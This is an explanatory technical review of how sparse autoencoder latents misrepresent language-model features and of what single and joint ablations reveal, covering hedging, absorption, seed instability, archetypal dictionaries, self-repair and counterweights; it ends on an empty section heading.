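The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. Many training methods also add a term to revive dead latents, which never fire.

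A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It does not require each latent to represent a single concept, so if a latent that mixes two concepts reconstructs the activations better, training will tend to produce that latent.

### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when a dictionary has too few latents for its correlated features. Its simplest case has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with directions at right angles. Each is either absent or present with strength 1, and $f_1$ is present 25% of the time. The autoencoder has only one latent, which would ideally represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$.

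Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the latent is on whenever $f_1$ is present and off otherwise, and leave the sparsity penalty aside. When the latent is off, the reconstruction is just the bias, and the best bias is the average activation in those cases, $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\,f_2$. When the latent is on, the best reconstruction is again the average, $f_1 + P(f_2 \mid f_1)\,f_2$. The latent has to supply the difference:

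$$f_1 + \left[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\right] f_2.$$

The bracket is the slope from a regression of $f_2$ on $f_1$. It is zero only if the two features are uncorrelated. Chanin and colleagues' four cases give:

| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Amount of $f_2$ in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
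| $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained autoencoders followed this pattern. With independent features, the latent matched $f_1$ and the bias contained $f_2$ with a strength of 0.2. With anti-correlated features, the latent contained a negative amount of $f_2$. When $f_2$ occurred only with $f_1$, the latent's overlap with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its overlap with $f_1$, slightly more than the table predicts. The encoder also included $f_2$, so the latent activated more strongly when $f_2$ was present. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and there are no biases, the best ratio of $f_2$ to $f_1$ is 0.24, and using it instead of pure $f_1$ lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

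This resembles omitted-variable bias in regression, where a predictor in the model absorbs the effect of a correlated predictor that was left out, except that in an autoencoder the feature itself changes. Deleting the latent also subtracts some of the $f_2$ direction, even on tokens where $f_2$ was absent, and a researcher who named the latent after $f_1$ will attribute the whole effect to $f_1$.

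A stronger sparsity penalty reduces hedging only when the features are positively correlated and $f_2$ sometimes occurs without $f_1$. Mixing in $f_2$ then makes the latent fire a little when $f_2$ is present alone, and a large enough penalty prevents this. The penalty doesn't discourage hedging when the features are anti-correlated, because the mixture never makes the latent fire more often. Nor does it help when $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$, because the latent is already on.

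When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents, it recovered the features exactly, whether they were positively correlated or anti-correlated. Correlation therefore does this damage only when the autoencoder has too few latents. The researchers expect this shortage in practice, since even the largest dictionaries seem to miss concepts that the language model represents.

### How much hedging occurs in language models

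Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't compare the latents with them directly. Chanin and colleagues instead checked what happens to the old latents when new ones are added. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one.

They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained the original, without additions, on the same further tokens. For each old latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is

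$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. A positive value means that the old latents moved along the new directions more than they would by chance.

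In tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents and below. It decreased as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. TopK-style dictionaries hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features. Layer choice made little difference.

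The positive values at large widths are weaker evidence than the trend. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and any random drift in the old ones probably lie mostly along these high-variance directions. Random directions don't, so subtracting their projection may leave some ordinary drift in the score. The metric also doesn't measure how strongly any two features are correlated.

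A case study by Chanin and colleagues supports this mechanism. When they added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, the new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. It had evidently been representing part of the style-sheet feature.

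### Absorption

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on cases that both should cover. For example, a latent for cities in the United States might fire on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have latents of their own.

The sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder combine features that occur together. Suppose that $f_1$ means "US city" and $f_2$ means "Detroit", so $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. With a separate latent for each feature, the word "Detroit" activates both with a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along $f_1 + f_2$ can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers the penalty by giving the Detroit latent this combined direction. It also subtracts some of $f_2$ from the city latent's encoder, which keeps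 that latent off on "Detroit" and the reconstruction perfect.

For attribution, this means that deleting the city latent has no effect on a prompt about Detroit, even if the model's answer depends on Detroit being a US city. The activation still contains the general feature, but the other latent now contributes it.

The two problems differ in most respects:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
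| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for few active latents |
| Features needed | Any correlated pair | A general and a specific one |
| Latents available | One for the pair | One for each |
| What goes wrong | Encoder and decoder mix both features | The general latent stops firing on specific cases |
| Wider dictionary | Less of it | More of it |

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, from a small innermost group up to the full dictionary, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. A general latent in the innermost group can't stop firing on Detroit and leave it to a more specific latent outside the group without making the inner reconstruction worse. But the innermost group is in effect a very narrow dictionary, which causes hedging.

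Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two errors have opposite signs. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each group $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss:

$$\sum_m \beta_m\left(\lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from that group and $S_m$ its sparsity penalty. In a toy problem with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the errors nearly cancel. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging with the most common one and slight absorption of the rarest.

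On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested groups and gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting autoencoder beat both the standard Matryoshka autoencoder and an ordinary one on several benchmarks. But higher multipliers did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Balancing the two errors is useful but doesn't remove either from every latent.

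### One direction spread over several latents

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report another way a dictionary can divide a feature, which they call feature sharding. Several latents can have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, so they fire in different contexts but add much the same thing to the reconstruction. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for colour in descriptions of people and another for colour elsewhere, instead of a single latent for colour.

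Zhang and Wang's main example is a pair of latents from a TopK dictionary of about 65,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. One fired on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions had a cosine of only 0.21. In the test data, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction, scaled to the same length, to activations where neither latent was firing. Both additions made one chosen next word more likely on most of the 18 prompts, and the two patterns of change had a cosine of 0.94.

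On any one prompt, whichever of these latents fires receives all the attribution. A ranking averaged over many prompts divides the attribution between them, so each looks less important than a single latent for the shared direction would. This mechanism differs from absorption, where one latent would naturally fire only in places where the other does. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fired in largely separate places, and that in 15.3% one latent fired mostly where the other did.

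However, the causal evidence covers only one pair of latents, and a cosine of 0.74 still leaves an angle of 42 degrees between them, so they may represent two related grammatical roles rather than one feature split in half. Zhang and Wang's broader survey of over 600 dictionaries gives more reason for concern. They found that near-duplicates were concentrated among the latents that account for most of the activation, which are also the most likely to rank highest in an attribution. In the median dictionary, the top quarter of latents by activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average.

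### Different seeds find different latents

Hedging and absorption make a latent a poor match for a concept. Separately, a latent may not reappear when training is repeated. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Because latents have no natural order, the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

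Only 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across random seeds, compared with 42% in a 32,000-latent dictionary for Pythia-160M. Even among eight other Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart. Many of the unshared latents were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal writing, and a description of it accurately predicted when it fired.

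A claim such as "this latent drives the model's refusals" may be true of one dictionary while another, equally good dictionary has no such latent. An ablation in the fixed language model can't reveal this problem, because the test uses only one dictionary.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and the same data in the same order. For every latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but the rate varied widely. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

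The 75% overlap is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30% because the two studies used different setups. Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a narrower dictionary, and they required only the decoder directions to match. Paulo and Belrose found that widening the dictionary or letting more latents fire at once lowers the overlap.

The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but deleting the unstable ones still did much less harm to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. This is reassuring for claims about the model's general behaviour, though a latent with little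 average effect could still determine the answer to a particular prompt.

With more training, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well, but few of the latents reappeared across seeds. Checking whether latents reappear is therefore a useful way to identify those that only look meaningful.

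### Correlation or low rank?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, as a group, occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones did, and that this part was similar from seed to seed. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about as well on the others. Dictionaries trained with different seeds apparently cover much the same region but divide it into different latents.

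To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the twenty had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed. Many sets of directions in a plane can produce similar sums, so the data identify the plane much better than the individual directions in it.

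That experiment shows that overlapping directions are enough to cause seed dependence without correlated values, since nothing in it made particular features occur together. GPT-2 is a less extreme case. Its unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and two regions that large would overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

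Correlated values can, in principle, create the same ambiguity. Suppose that two features at right angles always occur together, with strengths that vary independently, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. A TopK dictionary needs two active latents to reconstruct them, but its training objective does not favour the true directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, over a pair with a wider angle between them, such as $(1, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$, because both pairs reconstruct every case perfectly with positive strengths. An L1 penalty would favour the true pair, because when all directions are scaled to length 1, the wider pair needs strengths that add up to 27% more. This may partly explain why L1 dictionaries were more reproducible in both studies.

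Hedging is unlikely to be the main cause of seed dependence. It is worst in narrow dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found agree best across seeds. In the toy case, the mixed latent is the best solution available, so every seed should find roughly the same mixture. A latent can therefore be reproducible across seeds and still misrepresent the underlying features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption doesn't explain seed dependence well either, because longer training increases absorption but makes dictionaries agree more.

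No one yet knows how much of the instability in real dictionaries comes from correlated values. Measuring this would require varying how often features occur together while keeping their directions fixed, then counting how many latents reappear. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data for such an experiment, with adjustable correlations and hierarchies among the features.

### Do ablations carry over?

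Latents with similar directions can fire on different inputs, so deleting a latent may have a different effect from deleting its match. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using vision encoders rather than language models. A vision encoder turns an image into vectors, one for each patch, and refines them layer by layer, much as a language model does with tokens.

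Li deleted a latent and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's final output over 500 images. Li then deleted the matching latent from another seed's dictionary and recorded the change $\delta'$. The ablation carried over if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25.$$

A matching latent that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much just passes. Each setting had five dictionaries and 2,560 matched pairs:

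| Encoder and layer | Latents | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents or when the other dictionary had random directions, so a pass is good evidence of a real counterpart. But the range from 12% to 70% is too wide to assume that an ablation result will hold with a new seed.

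The usual matching threshold of 0.7 turns out to be too lenient for this purpose. The mismatch between what two latents add at their own layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well their firing agrees across the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable ratio, the mismatch can't be lower than $1 - c^2\rho^2$. At a cosine of 0.7 it is at least 0.51, about twice the limit, and getting it down to 0.25 takes a cosine of at least 0.87. In the DINOv2 layer 6 setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed Li's test.

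This mismatch predicted the outcome well, with errors on only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. It can be computed without running the later layers. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and on a new sample of latents. A few errors are unavoidable because later layers can magnify a small difference. For example, one pair had a mismatch of 0.18 at its own layer and 0.45 at the output, measured on images not used to select it.

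Li also tested whether a combination of latents could replace a missing match. When a latent had no good single match in the other dictionary, even a weighted sum of all that dictionary's latents rarely reproduced the effect of ablating it. In each setting, the weighted sum succeeded for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched latents. A subspace that reproduces across dictionaries may contain the right direction, but reproducing an ablation also requires adding that direction on the right inputs.

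The figures may not transfer to language models. The dictionaries were also trained on only 4,000 images, and in the worst setting an average of 552 latents fired per patch, far more than the 64 in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment.

### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

One remedy is to choose a different way of enforcing sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of dictionary on the same GPT-2 layer:

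| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Greater stability comes with worse reconstruction here, but JumpReLU loses less than one percentage point of explained variance and has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK. The ranking of methods by stability isn't settled, because Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 in the settings they chose.

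Gerasimov and colleagues built one dictionary from several seeds. They pooled the latents from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. With only a modest number of runs, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. However, further training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that some seed-dependent directions help with reconstruction.

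Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the training of a single dictionary instead. They noticed that in good latents the inner product of the encoder row and the decoder direction is usually close to 1, while in many poor ones it is close to 0. Their method fixes it at exactly 1. For a decoder direction $d$ and a freely trained vector $a$, the encoder row is

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\,d,$$

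which gives $w \cdot d = 1$ whatever $a$ is. On Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries from different seeds agreed better throughout training, and reconstruction improved as well. The method also nearly eliminated dead latents. That may account for part of the gain, since a latent that never fires receives little training and is likely to keep a direction that depends on the seed.

### The dispute over archetypal autoencoders

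The best-known remedy restricts the directions themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with an optional small deviation. In practice, they group the activations into clusters and use the cluster centres $C$, so the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1 and $\Lambda$ is the limited deviation. The idea is that directions tied to the data have less freedom to differ between runs. On the vision encoder DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and reconstruction was about equally good.

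Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the constraint did not produce this agreement. The public code computes the cluster centres once and initialises $W$ as the identity matrix, so every run begins with the same decoder directions. Runs that start in the same place can end up close together even if training doesn't bring them closer. The ordinary dictionaries in the comparison had different starting points.

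They therefore gave ordinary dictionaries the same starting directions. The distances in the table are averages of one minus the cosine between matched directions, so lower means more similar:

| | Distance, DINOv2 | $R^2$, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | $R^2$, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
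| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When training runs shared a starting point, ordinary dictionaries agreed more closely across runs than archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better. In another test on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal dictionaries from different random starts. During training, the average distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. It fell to 0.17 for ordinary dictionaries, so the archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

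Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate objection to the measure. If activations have a large average, all the cluster centres point roughly towards it, so any two have a high cosine similarity whatever they represent. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity between centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and almost zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues report standardising the data, which would have solved this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

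The criticism of the shared start is persuasive, and it applies beyond this method. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may also come partly from their starting weights. But the original claim about archetypal dictionaries was about vision models, and Brzozowski and Chung tested random starts for them on only one layer of a small language model. Their DINOv2 comparison used images of a single class, and they didn't try other settings of the method. They also don't dispute its other possible benefits. In Fel and colleagues' tests with images assembled from known objects, archetypal dictionaries had a latent that identified each object with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK.

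## What ablating one feature shows when others overlap with it

A latent's ablation score depends on what replaces it and on how the rest of the model responds, even when the language model and the dictionary are fixed. The same is true of any other component. Overlapping features affect both the replacement and the response.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input, and researchers usually average over several draws.

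Suppose two latents both fire with a strength of 1 on 10% of tokens and are both off on the rest. When they fire, their values are (1, 1). Zero ablation of the first latent changes this to (0, 1), and mean ablation changes it to (0.1, 1). Resample ablation gives (0, 1) nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the pair unchanged. So whenever one of these ablations changes anything, it creates a combination that never occurs in the data, even though resampling guarantees that the new value is realistic by itself.

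Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that there may be no input that produces the activations an ablation creates. In that case, the measured effect combines the loss of the feature with the later layers' response to an unfamiliar state. Ablating both latents together sets them to (0, 0), which does occur, but the resulting score measures their combined effect.

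### Two gates

Unfamiliar activations aren't the only problem. Even if the model handles every combination sensibly, the effect of removing one feature depends on what the model does with the others. Take two features that are each either on (1) or off (0), and a prompt on which both are on. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one feature is on, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. For comparison, the last column has a model that simply adds the two features:

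| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss from removing $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two single losses added up | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley credit for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Single ablations give the OR gate's features no credit, and they give the AND gate's features a total credit of twice the gate's output. Shapley values add up to the output for both gates. They average what a feature adds over the two possible orders. In the OR gate, a feature adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, and in the AND gate the reverse is true. Each feature gets 0.5 in both gates, so you can't tell from the Shapley values alone which gate produced them.

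The single and joint ablations together do distinguish the gates. The joint loss minus the sum of the single losses is

$$f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(1,1) - f(0,0),$$

which is 1 for OR, −1 for AND and 0 for the sum. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single ones when the features can replace each other, and falls short when each needs the other.

The same rule covers features that vary in strength. Suppose the output is a function $g$ of their total. If $g$ levels off at high values, the joint effect of ablating the features exceeds the sum of their individual effects, because one feature is nearly enough to produce the full output. If $g$ levels off at low values, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because removing one feature already causes most of the drop.

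If latents can replace each other, ablating them together has a larger effect than the sum of their single effects. A smaller joint effect is what an AND gate, which needs several latents at once, produces. It also occurs when a later latent has already dropped to zero and can't go any lower. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ablated latents in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the change in latents at a later layer. The ablated latents came mostly from the same biological pathway. Joint effects averaged 0.74 of the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. In the test of triples, the joint effect exceeded the sum for only 7 of 5,000 measured outcomes. Kendiukhov describes this as massive redundancy and concludes that the model has no AND gates. But smaller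 joint effects are consistent with AND gates and, if anything, suggest that these latents rarely replace each other.

### Correlated features with separate effects

Whether two features can replace each other is a fact about the model, while their correlation is a fact about the data. To see how the two interact, suppose each feature is on half the time and the correlation between them is $\rho$. Both are then on with probability $(1+\rho)/4$, and only $x_1$ is on with probability $(1-\rho)/4$. These are the losses from zero ablation, averaged over all inputs:

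| | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| OR, removing $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| OR, removing both | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| AND, removing $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| AND, removing both | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Sum, removing $x_1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum, removing both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a model adds the effects of its features, correlation between them doesn't change the result of ablating one. For example, two latents might fire together on nearly every legal contract and each raise the score of the word "hereby" by 1. Removing either one lowers the score by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. A high correlation between two latents is therefore no reason to assume that ablating one will understate its effect.

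In the OR gate, correlation makes each feature look less important because inputs with only one of them on become rare. But the features are redundant even when they are independent. Both are still on for a quarter of inputs, and removing either one on those inputs doesn't change the output.

Additivity can disappear if the researcher scores the ablation by squared error instead of by the output. Let a model predict its target perfectly as $x_1 + x_2$, with both features standardised and correlated at 0.9. Replacing either feature with its mean adds an error of 1. Replacing both adds

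$$1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8,$$

far more than the sum of the two, although the model has no OR gate. The two removals usually push the prediction in the same direction, and squaring magnifies their combined error. At a correlation of −0.9 the joint error would be only 0.2. A joint ablation is thus better evidence of redundancy if it measures the output on each input and not just the average loss.

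### Self-repair

When components in different layers overlap, ablating the earlier one can change what the later one does. The classic example comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small solves the task with the help of a few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) called "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", began to do the copying.

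In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On prompts about facts, they compared two measures of a layer's importance: its direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the logit (the raw score) of the model's preferred next token, and the drop in that logit after resample ablation. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and also takes an input away from later layers.

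In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

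Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured this for single heads in several models on ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

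They identified two causes. The first is layer normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the logit is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

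where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the stream shrinks by just enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation can shrink the stream the most, so they advise against it.

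The second cause is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose that component $P$ adds 1 to a logit and a later component $N$ responds to $P$'s output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating $P$ removes the 1, but it also removes the reason for subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The scores for the two components depend heavily on the method:

| | $P$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|
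| Direct effect | 1 | −0.7 |
| Loss from ablating it alone | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Shapley credit | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Ablating both lowers the logit by 0.3, which exceeds the sum of the single losses (−0.4), as in an OR gate. This gap alone therefore can't distinguish an eraser from a backup. Ablating only the later component can, because removing an idle backup changes nothing and removing an eraser raises the logit.

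Rushing and Nanda found that in real models, a few neurons often did much of the erasing, but these neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, as $N$ was. One ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so they changed a component's activation in steps.

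They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the lead that the right answer had over the wrong one. They then set the core's activation to

$$m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, at $\lambda = 0$ the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues call $\lambda$ the dose.

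At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer's lead. A component that switches on only when the core's signal disappears should contribute the same amount at first and then suddenly more. If a component always responds in proportion to the core, its contribution should follow a straight line, $\text{own} + \gamma\lambda$. They call the component a counterweight if the slope $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

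One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B is an example. On true statements, it reduced the right answer's lead by 2.86 in the intact model and by only 0.50 with the core fully swapped. It did not help the right answer at any dose in this range, but a researcher who looked only at the change would have counted the smaller reduction as repair.

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. They also ran the test on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed a line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Earlier research had found that the head with the steepest slope suppresses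 whatever token the model is about to predict.

When counterweights overlap, one can hide another. Another head in the indirect-object task had a curved response with no reliable slope. Swapping the steepest counterweight as well made the curve nearly straight and almost quadrupled the slope.

I find the argument convincing for neurons like the one in Qwen, but less so for the backup heads. A head whose output grows gradually as the name movers weaken would also give a straight line with a negative slope. For instance, a contribution of $0.1 - 0.1\lambda$ is zero in the intact model, 0.1 at the midpoint and 0.2 after a full swap. One could describe this as a constant opposition of 0.1 that goes away, or as a backup that turns on gradually. One of the seven "counterweights" is a name mover that helps produce the right name, so a negative slope doesn't mean a component is harmful overall.

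The line is also only an approximation. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted responses at intermediate doses much better, and responses levelled off beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that switch on only after an ablation. They also chose the components in the true-or-false test because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the 52 counterweights are little evidence of how common counterweights are in general.

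The dose scale is useful even if one rejects the explanation, because it shows how much the standard ablations differ. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, the activation at dose $\lambda$ is $2 + \lambda$. If the average over the dataset is 2, mean ablation gives $\lambda = 0$, as intended. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = -2$, which makes the true statement look more false than the false one. Resample ablation from a balanced dataset gives roughly 1 or −1, depending on the draw. Mean ablation can also go wrong for individual pairs. If the two activations are 2.6 and 2.4, replacing the first with 2 gives $\lambda = -5$. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data.

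### How counterweights differ from suppressors

Counterweights resemble suppressors because both counteract a feature that supports the answer, but a counterweight responds to the signal itself, while a classical suppressor carries only noise. Removing $N$ from the erasure example raises the correct token's logit from 0.3 to 1. Whether this improves the model depends on whether it was already overconfident.

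A counterweight's activity is therefore correlated with the answer, so the closer analogy is negative suppression, where a predictor rises with the target but has a negative weight. A probe might use a counterweight as a good indicator of truth, and steering with the probe's weights would then push the answer the wrong way. Ahmad and colleagues suggest this possibility but don't test it.

### Removing many latents at once

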